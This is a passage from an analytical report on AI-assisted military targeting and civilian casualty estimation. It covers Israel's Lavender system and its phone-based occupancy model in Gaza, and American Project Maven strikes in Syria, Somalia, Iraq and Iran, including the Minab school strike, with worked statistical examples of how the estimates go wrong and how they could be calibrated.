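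If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number could be higher, because a senior officer called B. said that staff lowered the score needed for an attack when they ran short of targets. For example, if 10% of the first 20,000 names were wrong and 30% of the next 17,000 were, the list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. The sample also seems to have tested for links to Hamas, which is a looser standard than being a fighter.

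B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The check could reveal that a fighter's wife was using his phone, but not that his brother or son was. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

According to the IDF, its directives require an analyst to verify independently that every target is lawful. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) found that practice varied. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for the article, most of them anonymously. Some officers said they confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said other units accepted a listing in Lavender as enough. The IDF replied that superiors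 would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be partly true, since some units may not have followed the directive.

As with the mistaken American strikes, each such error also means that the forecast of civilian deaths omits the target himself, and that the strike lacks the military advantage the commander weighed against the other deaths.

### Estimating occupants from phone data

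Five sources told +972 Magazine in 2023 that target files for private homes listed how many civilians were likely to die. One said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Later accounts of how officers obtained the number do not support that claim.

According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley and his colleagues, officers routinely used a simple statistical model. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from signals at mobile-phone towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to work out what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate:

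*estimated occupants* = *pre-war residents of the building* × *share of the sector's residents who remain*

The American formula starts from floor area and a standard population density. In the Israeli version, software estimated a building's pre-war population from its size and a list of its residents, according to +972 Magazine's sources. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held ten people was counted as holding five.

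Some of the population data may have been old. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found population figures for each of the 620 sectors in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, and the figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people had not been born ten years earlier.

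Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley and his colleagues that officers often lacked the time or resources for this when the target was a low-ranking militant. The military had used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and some officers had to propose a certain number of new ones each day.

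### Why the average fails where people gather

Suppose a sector has 40 houses, each with ten residents before the war. Three-quarters of the residents have left, and the phone data capture this exactly, so the model estimates 2.5 people per house. But 60 of the 100 people who remain are in one house, whose owners have taken in displaced relatives.

| Houses | People really in each | Model's estimate for each | Error for each house |
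|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crowded house | 60 | 2.5 | 57.5 too low |
| 10 partly occupied houses | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 too low |
| 29 empty houses | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 too high |
| All 40 houses | 100 in total | 100 in total | None in total |

The total is right, although the estimate for every house is wrong. The forecasts would be correct on average if officers bombed houses at random, but they were looking for particular people, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a marked man's phone reached his home. If strikes hit only the 11 occupied houses, each house hit has an average of 9.1 people inside, 3.6 times the estimate. A model that is accurate for a whole neighbourhood can therefore underestimate the harm from the strikes that officers choose.

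The error is larger still from the residents' point of view. Sixty people live in a house of 60, and the other 40 live in houses of four. The average resident is therefore in a house with this many people:

(60 × 60 + 40 × 4) / 100 = 37.6

The more people gather in a few buildings, the larger this number becomes, while the model's estimate stays at 2.5.

Something similar seems to have happened on 16 November 2023, when Israeli aircraft hit a house on the edge of Gaza City. The IDF said it had been trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside when it was hit, and gave Kingsley and his colleagues a family tree with names and photographs. They counted at least 42 dead. The area was largely deserted, and if 75% of its residents had left, the model would have put four people in the house.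 The IDF's actual estimate for the strike is not public.

Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even an officer who tried to trace the pre-war residents' phones might have found none. Outages also distort the figure for the whole sector. In the example, if half of the remaining residents could not charge their phones, the sector would look 87.5% empty and the estimate for each house would fall to 1.25. Comparing phone use with pre-war levels accounts for small children who never had phones. But if the people who stay are more likely to be children, elderly or disabled than those who leave, the estimate will be too low.

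Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In one attack on a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad, the gap was seven hours. The money changer had left by then, and the bomb killed two women.

The military was still using the method in 2025, according to two intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). The military marked a sector green when the model showed that no more than 20% of the residents remained, so it counted a house with ten pre-war residents as having two. One source said the part of Khan Younis where he was working was entirely green, although many people clearly still lived there. +972 Magazine also learned of a strike on a school that killed three times as many civilians as the military had estimated were inside. The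 IDF had not commented when the article appeared.

From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the method was producing dangerously inaccurate estimates, according to two American military officials. Kingsley and his colleagues also report that Israeli Air Force analysts called for more drone surveillance in internal assessments but saw little response for at least several weeks.

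The IDF did not answer The New York Times's questions about the model. It said its methods followed the law, and it had told the Guardian that it used a variety of methods to make the most accurate assessment possible in the circumstances. Just Security suggests the IDF might also argue that it may have had no practical way to get better information early in the war, and that a rough statistical estimate can be better than none. But Just Security doubts that officers were so rarely able to check a house before bombing it, because Gaza is only about 25 miles long and Israeli drones watch it constantly. Officers were short of time partly because the military had chosen to attack so many low-ranking men at home.

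### Casualty limits after 7 October 2023

The Israeli limits work much like the NCV in the American method. Kingsley and his colleagues traced the changes through military orders and verified the contents with officers familiar with the orders.

| Date | Targets | Civilians at risk without special permission |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Most targets | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
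| 7 October 2023 | All militants, including the lowest-ranking | Up to 20 per strike |
| 8 October 2023 | All strikes in Gaza combined | Up to 500 a day; the military removed this cap two days later |
| 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to troops | Up to 10 per strike |
| Late January 2024 | Nearly all targets except the most senior commanders | Up to 10 per strike |

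The sources in +972 Magazine gave similar figures for the first weeks. One said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant was 20, and another said 15. A source identified as B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then a cut to five, then another rise. Different units may have had different instructions, or B. may have misremembered.

Commanders accepted far more deaths when the target was senior. Four officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that generals, and sometimes political leaders, had approved a few strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. One source told +972 Magazine that the military had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

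The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It called the war "unprecedented" and cited the Hamas attack, Hamas's tunnels and its fighters' practice of hiding among civilians. It said it assesses the expected harm and military advantage of each strike individually and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. According to +972 Magazine's sources, officers made no such individual assessment for junior militants.

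Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had found in any comparable period anywhere in the previous decade. This is consistent with the higher limits on expected civilian deaths, but it doesn't show that the estimates were too low, because officers may have foreseen those deaths.

### How the limits affect the estimates

A high limit makes a careful estimate less useful to the officer approving the strike. Suppose the model estimates three civilians in each of 100 houses, but 50 houses actually contain five or fewer, 30 contain six to ten, 15 contain 11 to 20 and five contain more than 20. At an hour per house, a proper check of all 100 would take 100 hours. It would find 50 houses over a limit of five, but only five over a limit of 20.

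| Limit per strike | Houses that a check would show to be over the limit | Hours of checking to find each one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |

With a limit of 20, an officer would spend 20 hours finding one house that needed higher approval. B. said superiors shouted at staff to bring them more targets, and under that pressure it would be easy to skip the check.

This reasoning applies only if officers base the decision on the limit alone. An officer who also judged proportionality, as the law requires, would still want to know whether a strike was likely to kill two civilians or 18. The dispute about individual assessments therefore matters for the quality of the estimates as well as for the law.

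A low limit can also distort estimates by giving officers a reason to keep them low, and it then protects civilians poorly. B. said that the cut to five made attacks very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Officers in that position can check the house and perhaps lose the target, or rely on the neighbourhood average and keep the target. The two sources from 2025 said that the low estimates let the military approve more strikes and describe them as proportionate. Ben Daniel (2026) similarly argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. The published evidence does not establish that commanders chose the model for this reason, and one source told +972 Magazine that they had adopted it because it was faster.

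Officers also had little reason to fear that anyone would discover a bad estimate. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to phone calls between bereaved relatives to learn how many civilians had died. The sources in +972 Magazine said the military had stopped doing this after strikes on junior militants marked by AI, and did not always know whether the target himself was dead. Eleven officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilian dead. So the recording probability was likely close to zero for many strikes.

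The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents and that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. By December 2024, Kingsley and his colleagues knew of only two officers who had lost their posts over the air campaign, both after a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

### The database of dead fighters

Israeli intelligence did keep a record of the militants it believed it had killed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (2025), a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures from a classified database of 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. The Gaza health ministry, whose count does not separate civilians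 from fighters, had recorded about 53,000 deaths. If everyone else was a civilian, the civilian share was:

1 − (8,900 / 53,000) ≈ 83%

Using only the certain deaths, the share rises to 86%.

The 83% is the share of the dead who were not listed as fighters, and the civilian share could be lower. The journalists' sources said that the true number of dead militants was probably higher than the database count, because the database left out unidentified bodies and men who fought without belonging to either group. It also left out Hamas politicians, whom Israel considers lawful targets, although +972 Magazine says they are not.

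The dead would have to include many unnamed fighters to match the ratios Israeli officials have claimed. In December 2023 an IDF spokesman claimed that two civilians had died for every militant. For that ratio to hold in May 2025, about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead would have to be fighters, nearly twice the number in the database. For the one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024, 26,500 would have to be fighters.

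Statistical estimates suggest that the health ministry's total is also missing many deaths. Counting them could raise or lower the civilian share. If the ministry had missed 20,000 people, 5,000 of them fighters, the share would be 81%. The list itself may also contain errors. According to the sources, it drew on documents that the military had acquired from the armed groups, and the journalists could not verify them.

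The military had earlier published much higher figures for dead militants, including 17,000 in August 2024. A security source said those figures relied largely on officers' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

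The IDF confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures in its first reply to +972 Magazine. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the IDF said the figures were "incorrect" and did not match its systems, but it gave no alternative figures.

A separate source, the Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), points to a similar or higher civilian share, about 94%, for the Israeli offensive that began in March 2025. It uses data from ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks political violence, and covers only some months of the war.

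A high civilian share does not show that the phone model failed. An 83% share means about five civilians died for each listed fighter, and the October 2023 rules allowed up to 20 for even the lowest-ranking fighter. If every strike had killed one fighter and the 20 civilians planners expected, the forecasts would have been correct and 95% of the dead would have been civilians. The total also includes people killed by ground troops, and possibly nobody estimated those deaths in advance.

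### Disclosures in 2026

On 29 January 2026, an unnamed senior Israeli military official told Israeli journalists that about 71,000 people had died in Gaza, which matched the health ministry's count, according to The American Israelite's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war* (2026). The next day, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026).

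The official said that the military was still working out how many of the dead were combatants. Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* (2026) cites an earlier IDF claim of at least 22,000 dead militants, and All Israel News' *Gaza death toll* (2026) gives an Israeli estimate of about 25,000. With the ministry's total of 71,667, those figures imply that 69% or 65% of the dead, respectively, were civilians. If the military still relied on commanders' reports for either figure, some of the people counted as militants may have been civilians.

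According to All Israel News, the military also recognised that the ministry's list may not include people still buried under rubble. Hazem Malaka told The New York Times that this was true of most of the dead in his family's house.

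## What is known about AI-assisted American strikes

Much less is public about AI in American strikes than about AI in the bombing of Gaza. Journalists have linked Project Maven to particular strikes in Syria, Iraq and Iran, and have compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven there. The casualty estimates planners made before these strikes are not public, so more is known about the harm, and how the military recorded it, than about the forecasts.

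### A vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, who investigated the case for Airwars, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends about 300 metres from the compound. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

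The military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American public radio network NPR, but never released the results. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* first revealed Maven's role in 2026. The military has not publicly confirmed which vehicle the software found, or what the commander was told about it.

If the account is right, the software found a vehicle, as it was supposed to, and the mistake came afterwards, when someone judged that the people inside were a threat.

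Better detection can increase civilian harm if crews do not also get better at judging which vehicles carry civilians. Suppose 100 vehicles pass near raids like this one, ten carrying fighters and 90 carrying civilians. Crews notice half of each group and attack one in ten of the civilian vehicles they notice, or 4.5 on average. With software that finds 90% of vehicles, they notice nine vehicles carrying fighters instead of five, but they also attack an average of 8.1 civilian vehicles. A test of the software would show that detection had risen from 50% to 90%, but not that attacks on civilian vehicles had also risen.

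The official tally would not reveal the problem either, because the military rejected Barakat's claim.

### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes their investigation and gives the main figures.

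| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes:

79 / 25 ≈ (153 / 64) × (0.52 / 0.39) ≈ 2.4 × 1.3 ≈ 3.2

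If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the higher average per strike.

That higher average could be chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the 153 (one in five) were harmful. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of harmful strikes runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. A few very deadly strikes could also greatly affect the number of deaths per strike.

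The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be chance, but Maven was only one of several changes. According to The Intercept, strikes in Somalia had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened those rules. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increased its use of private contractors.

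The increase seems to have begun before Maven. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts define a strike the same way, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the earlier period took place in 2017, so the yearly number had more than doubled before the software arrived. It then rose to an average of about 76 over the next two years. The rules had also started to loosen in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops.

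Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up the targeting process, so its developers would have expected strikes to rise. The two changes could also have reinforced each other, since software that finds more suspects leads to more strikes when commanders need less certainty to attack them. Comparing totals before and after December 2017 cannot separate these effects.

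The Intercept (2023) found that in one of the later strikes, near El Burr on 1 April 2018, the task force had mistaken a woman and her child for one adult man. It is not publicly known whether Maven processed the video. Software that reliably counted people might have helped the crew notice the child, but a wrong label might have made them more confident in their mistake.

The early models were often unreliable. Manson reports that their detection accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. That is far below the roughly 80% reported from the first combat trials, though the figures may measure different things. The low figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models had trained on footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She writes that "the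 operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

The official record is too sparse to test any of this. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists five civilian deaths that the military has accepted since 2007, while Airwars estimates 91 to 167. Airwars' counts probably miss some deaths too. According to The Intercept, mobile phones often fail in rural Somalia because al-Shabaab makes the local carrier suspend its service. A change in the quality of reporting between the two periods would also affect the comparison.

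### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

An American official said publicly that AI had helped to find targets for the American strikes in Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024. American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, after a drone attack in Jordan killed three Americans. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar had to identify his remains, and told Airwars that the family took two days to gather them.

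That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used "computer vision to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls this the first such public statement by the American military about individual strikes. Moore did not say that software had picked out the car, or that anyone had relied on it to check for people nearby.

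The military accepted that civilians had died, but its figures changed. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, reposted from The Independent, says that a civilian harm report in late 2024 found two civilian deaths "more likely than not". According to Airwars, the Pentagon's review the following summer acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. Other reports put the number of civilians killed at up to three and said that the strikes had killed up to five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, an Iraqi paramilitary force with Iranian backing.

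In January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family. The letter did not mention how he had died. Anmar said the family received no payment from the American military.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

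The second answer makes the first much weaker. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target. If investigators never record the use of AI, finding no indication of it doesn't show whether anyone used it.

Some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. In 2025, the head of NGA, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. That was after al-Rawi's death, and it is not clear whether the disclosure stays with a target through to the strike and the later assessment. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state is responsible for knowing whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

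### Why a missing log prevents evaluation

Even a perfect count of civilian harm would not make up for a missing record of AI use. Suppose a command carries out 1,000 strikes, half of them with AI, and knows for certain that 50 harmed civilians. Every row below is consistent with those figures.

| Harmful strikes with AI | Harmful strikes without AI | Risk with AI compared with the risk without it |
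|---|---|---|
| 10 of 500 | 40 of 500 | A quarter |
| 25 of 500 | 25 of 500 | The same |
| 40 of 500 | 10 of 500 | Four times as high |

Officials who believed in the software could assume the first row, and its critics could assume the last. Counting more strikes would not help either side, because the command would still not know which column each harmful strike belonged in.

A yes-or-no entry on AI use would have helped in 2024, but it may already be too crude. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If nearly every entry is "yes", few strikes without AI remain for comparison. The entry would have to record what the software did, since a program that proposes a target can cause different errors from one that only shows it on a map. The dispute about the Minab school depends on this distinction.

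### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Fifteen of the children were six years old. The city's prosecutor had counted 156 dead. Iranian state media had reported 168 and some early news stories 175, so the first figures were probably somewhat too high.

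The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the strikes on Minab and Lamerd. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that American forces had acted recklessly before both strikes. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

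The mission's findings are not binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would apply. Its investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and video. But an internet shutdown in Iran hindered them, and the United States did not answer their requests for information. They were therefore more confident about what the missile hit than about why planners had chosen that target.

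The American government has not directly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that by October the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to hold it until after the elections on 3 November. No release since then is publicly known.

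### Old data and missed warnings

The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard's naval compound. Amnesty International found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The Washington Post, in an analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and noted that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had its own website. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began, about ten years after the change.

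The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on a Los Angeles Times report, says that an American intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The people who needed the analyst's note never saw it. Investigators blamed the missed note and computer systems that did not share information.

Officials may have had a later chance to catch the error. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the sources believed this had contributed directly to the strike. Only the unpublished investigation could show whether an alert appeared for this site and, if so, who dismissed it.

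There is no public information on how long anyone spent rechecking the school, but the general pace was fast. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of new locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and that some of the intelligence was several years old. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through the Maven Smart System on the first day. Rechecking 1,000 targets for an hour each would have taken 125 analysts a full eight-hour day.

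But the error at Minab was about ten years old, so staff could have checked the site at any point before the war. The number of targets explains only why a check made in the rush of the first day might have failed.

The American limit on the age of imagery might not have caught the error either. An analyst can look at a picture taken last month and still believe an old label that calls the building a naval facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the label. Software can make that comparison in fine detail, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

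The wrong label probably affected the casualty forecast as well. Under the 2015 American rules, planners seem not to count people inside a target they consider purely military. If they classed the school that way, its pupils and teachers would have added nothing to the estimate. Even a 2% chance that the label was wrong would have meant about three expected deaths, given the 157 people who died:

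0.02 × 157 ≈ 3

### Whether AI helped to choose the school

Public accounts of AI's role seem to conflict. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame for the strike. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described the strike as a human error of a kind common in war. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The Times added that Claude works with Maven to find points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets, which is a smaller role than The Decoder describes.

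Other accounts give the software a larger role. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list "without adequate human supervision". Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision, though this was his opinion rather than the finding of an investigation.

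These accounts can mostly be true together: people failed to update the database, the software recommended a site the database listed as military, and people approved it. "Human error" would then explain where the mistake began, but it would not show that the software had no effect. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

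It is unknown whether planners would have attacked the school without Maven. The site was already in the military's files, so analysts working by hand might have chosen it too. Or they might have worked through fewer targets, and either never reached the school or had time to look at it properly. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. To answer, the Pentagon would have to show when the site was added to the target list, what the software recommended and what the reviewers saw.

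Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for rechecking planned targets. Such a tool could plausibly have identified a school with a website and a playground. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform already contained warnings that officials ignored, so another alert will help only if someone has the time and authority to act on it.

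### Claims that AI makes targeting more precise

Supporters say these tools protect civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and had left the American military better prepared to win wars in a "precise" manner. Manson said in an interview reposted by techyes that many of the military's operators had wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, which is evidence of their motives rather than of the results.

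Some advocates for civilians also see promise in the technology. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties", but she said people should remain accountable.

Most of the figures officials have published concern speed and staffing. Moore said that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed". Whitworth said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets, and that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September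 warned that such systems may work faster than people can verify their output.

The available accuracy figures measure how well the software recognises objects. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. A precise weapon also does not correct a mistake in choosing the target. The UN mission found, for example, that the missile at Minab hit the building it was meant to hit.

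To support the claim about civilians, the Pentagon would need to compare civilian harm in similar strikes with and without AI. If 20% of strikes without AI harmed civilians and AI reduced this to 15%, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Airwars' data on Somalia cover 217 strikes in total. The war with Iran involved enough strikes, but perhaps too few of them were carried out without Maven.

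A lower risk per strike might also fail to reduce total civilian harm. If AI halved the average harm per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total harm would rise by half. Whether that counts as an improvement depends partly on what the force would have done without AI. Some of the extra strikes might replace slower or more destructive attacks, while others might not have happened without the software.

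Shabibi (2026) concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly describes the public data, but those data would miss one benefit that supporters expect. If software shows a crew that children are near a target and the commander cancels the strike, the cancellation won't appear in casualty records. The Pentagon could count such cancellations and report how many followed an AI warning, but no such count is public.

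## Ways to check and correct the estimates

No public study compares the American military's casualty estimates with the results of its strikes. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Sarah Sewall and Lawrence Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff in 2010, called for validating collateral damage estimation with real-world data, according to Defense Daily. Lewis repeated the call in *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 follow-up published by Just Security, because the method had "never been calibrated with real world data".

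In January 2021 Lewis told Defense Daily that nothing had happened because nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for such work and it had no budget. He also could not say whether DCiDE, a CDE program that the Air Force had described as mandatory across the services, helped reduce civilian casualties. But he saw a "systematic problem" with strikes on buildings, which often hurt civilians whom planners had not expected.

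Lewis argued in the 2018 article that if the military's counts of civilian casualties are generally too low, its forecasts probably are too. The link is indirect, because the Level 5 formula doesn't use past casualties. Low counts give commanders little reason to doubt the formula.

### What a test would need

Calibration means checking forecasts against outcomes and adjusting the method until the two agree. Staff would have to record each forecast before the strike, along with the weapon, the time and the number of people they assumed were in each building. Strikes rated "low" at Levels 1 to 4 have no casualty estimate, but researchers could still find out how often those strikes hurt civilians.

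Some strikes have no forecast. Before the bombing at Mosul al-Jadida, which killed more than 100 civilians, planners did not make even an informal estimate for the building, according to Defense Daily. The commander said snipers were an immediate threat and surveillance had suggested a low probability of civilians inside. A test limited to strikes with written estimates would leave out this strike, one of the deadliest of that war. Researchers could group such cases separately and record what the planners believed at the time.

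Investigators who do not depend on the military's view of the strike must record the outcomes, and they must include the wounded, as the American casualty estimate does. The test also needs enough strikes to estimate the rate precisely. If investigators visit 20 randomly chosen strikes with a forecast of zero and find that one hurt civilians, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 24%. If they visit 200 and find ten that did, the interval narrows to about 3% to 9%. Average casualties are harder to measure than the share of harmful strikes, because one collapsed building can account for most of the victims.

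The test could show that some estimates are too high. In those cases, Lewis argued, a better model would give commanders more freedom to act. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out. If planners forecast an average of three casualties for each warehouse and one for each family house, but the true averages are one and three, the forecast total will still be correct for an equal number of each. Researchers therefore need separate results for different kinds of target.

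A method that is right on average can also look biased if researchers see only the strikes that commanders approved. For example, if a strike on any of 100 targets would hurt ten civilians, a method might estimate 5 for half of the targets and 15 for the rest. With a limit of 10, commanders approve only the 50 strikes with low estimates, and each one hurts twice as many people as forecast. Keeping the estimates for rejected strikes would help researchers detect this effect. Commanders would still need corrected estimates, because a strike with an estimate of 5 would hurt ten people.

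### The 2022 action plan

*Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024) describes the Pentagon's most ambitious attempt at reform. Defence secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm after the Kabul strike and press reports about the Baghuz strike, and released it in August 2022 with 11 objectives and 166 new posts. Under the plan, staff were to study civilian life around targets, guard against misidentification and confirmation bias, and keep standard records of harm that the whole department could learn from.

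Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army opened it in April 2023 with five military staff, according to the Department of War. In July 2024 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the current edition of the CDE method and a separate instruction on civilian harm, CJCSI 5840.01. The Center used that instruction when writing its guidance on harm assessments.

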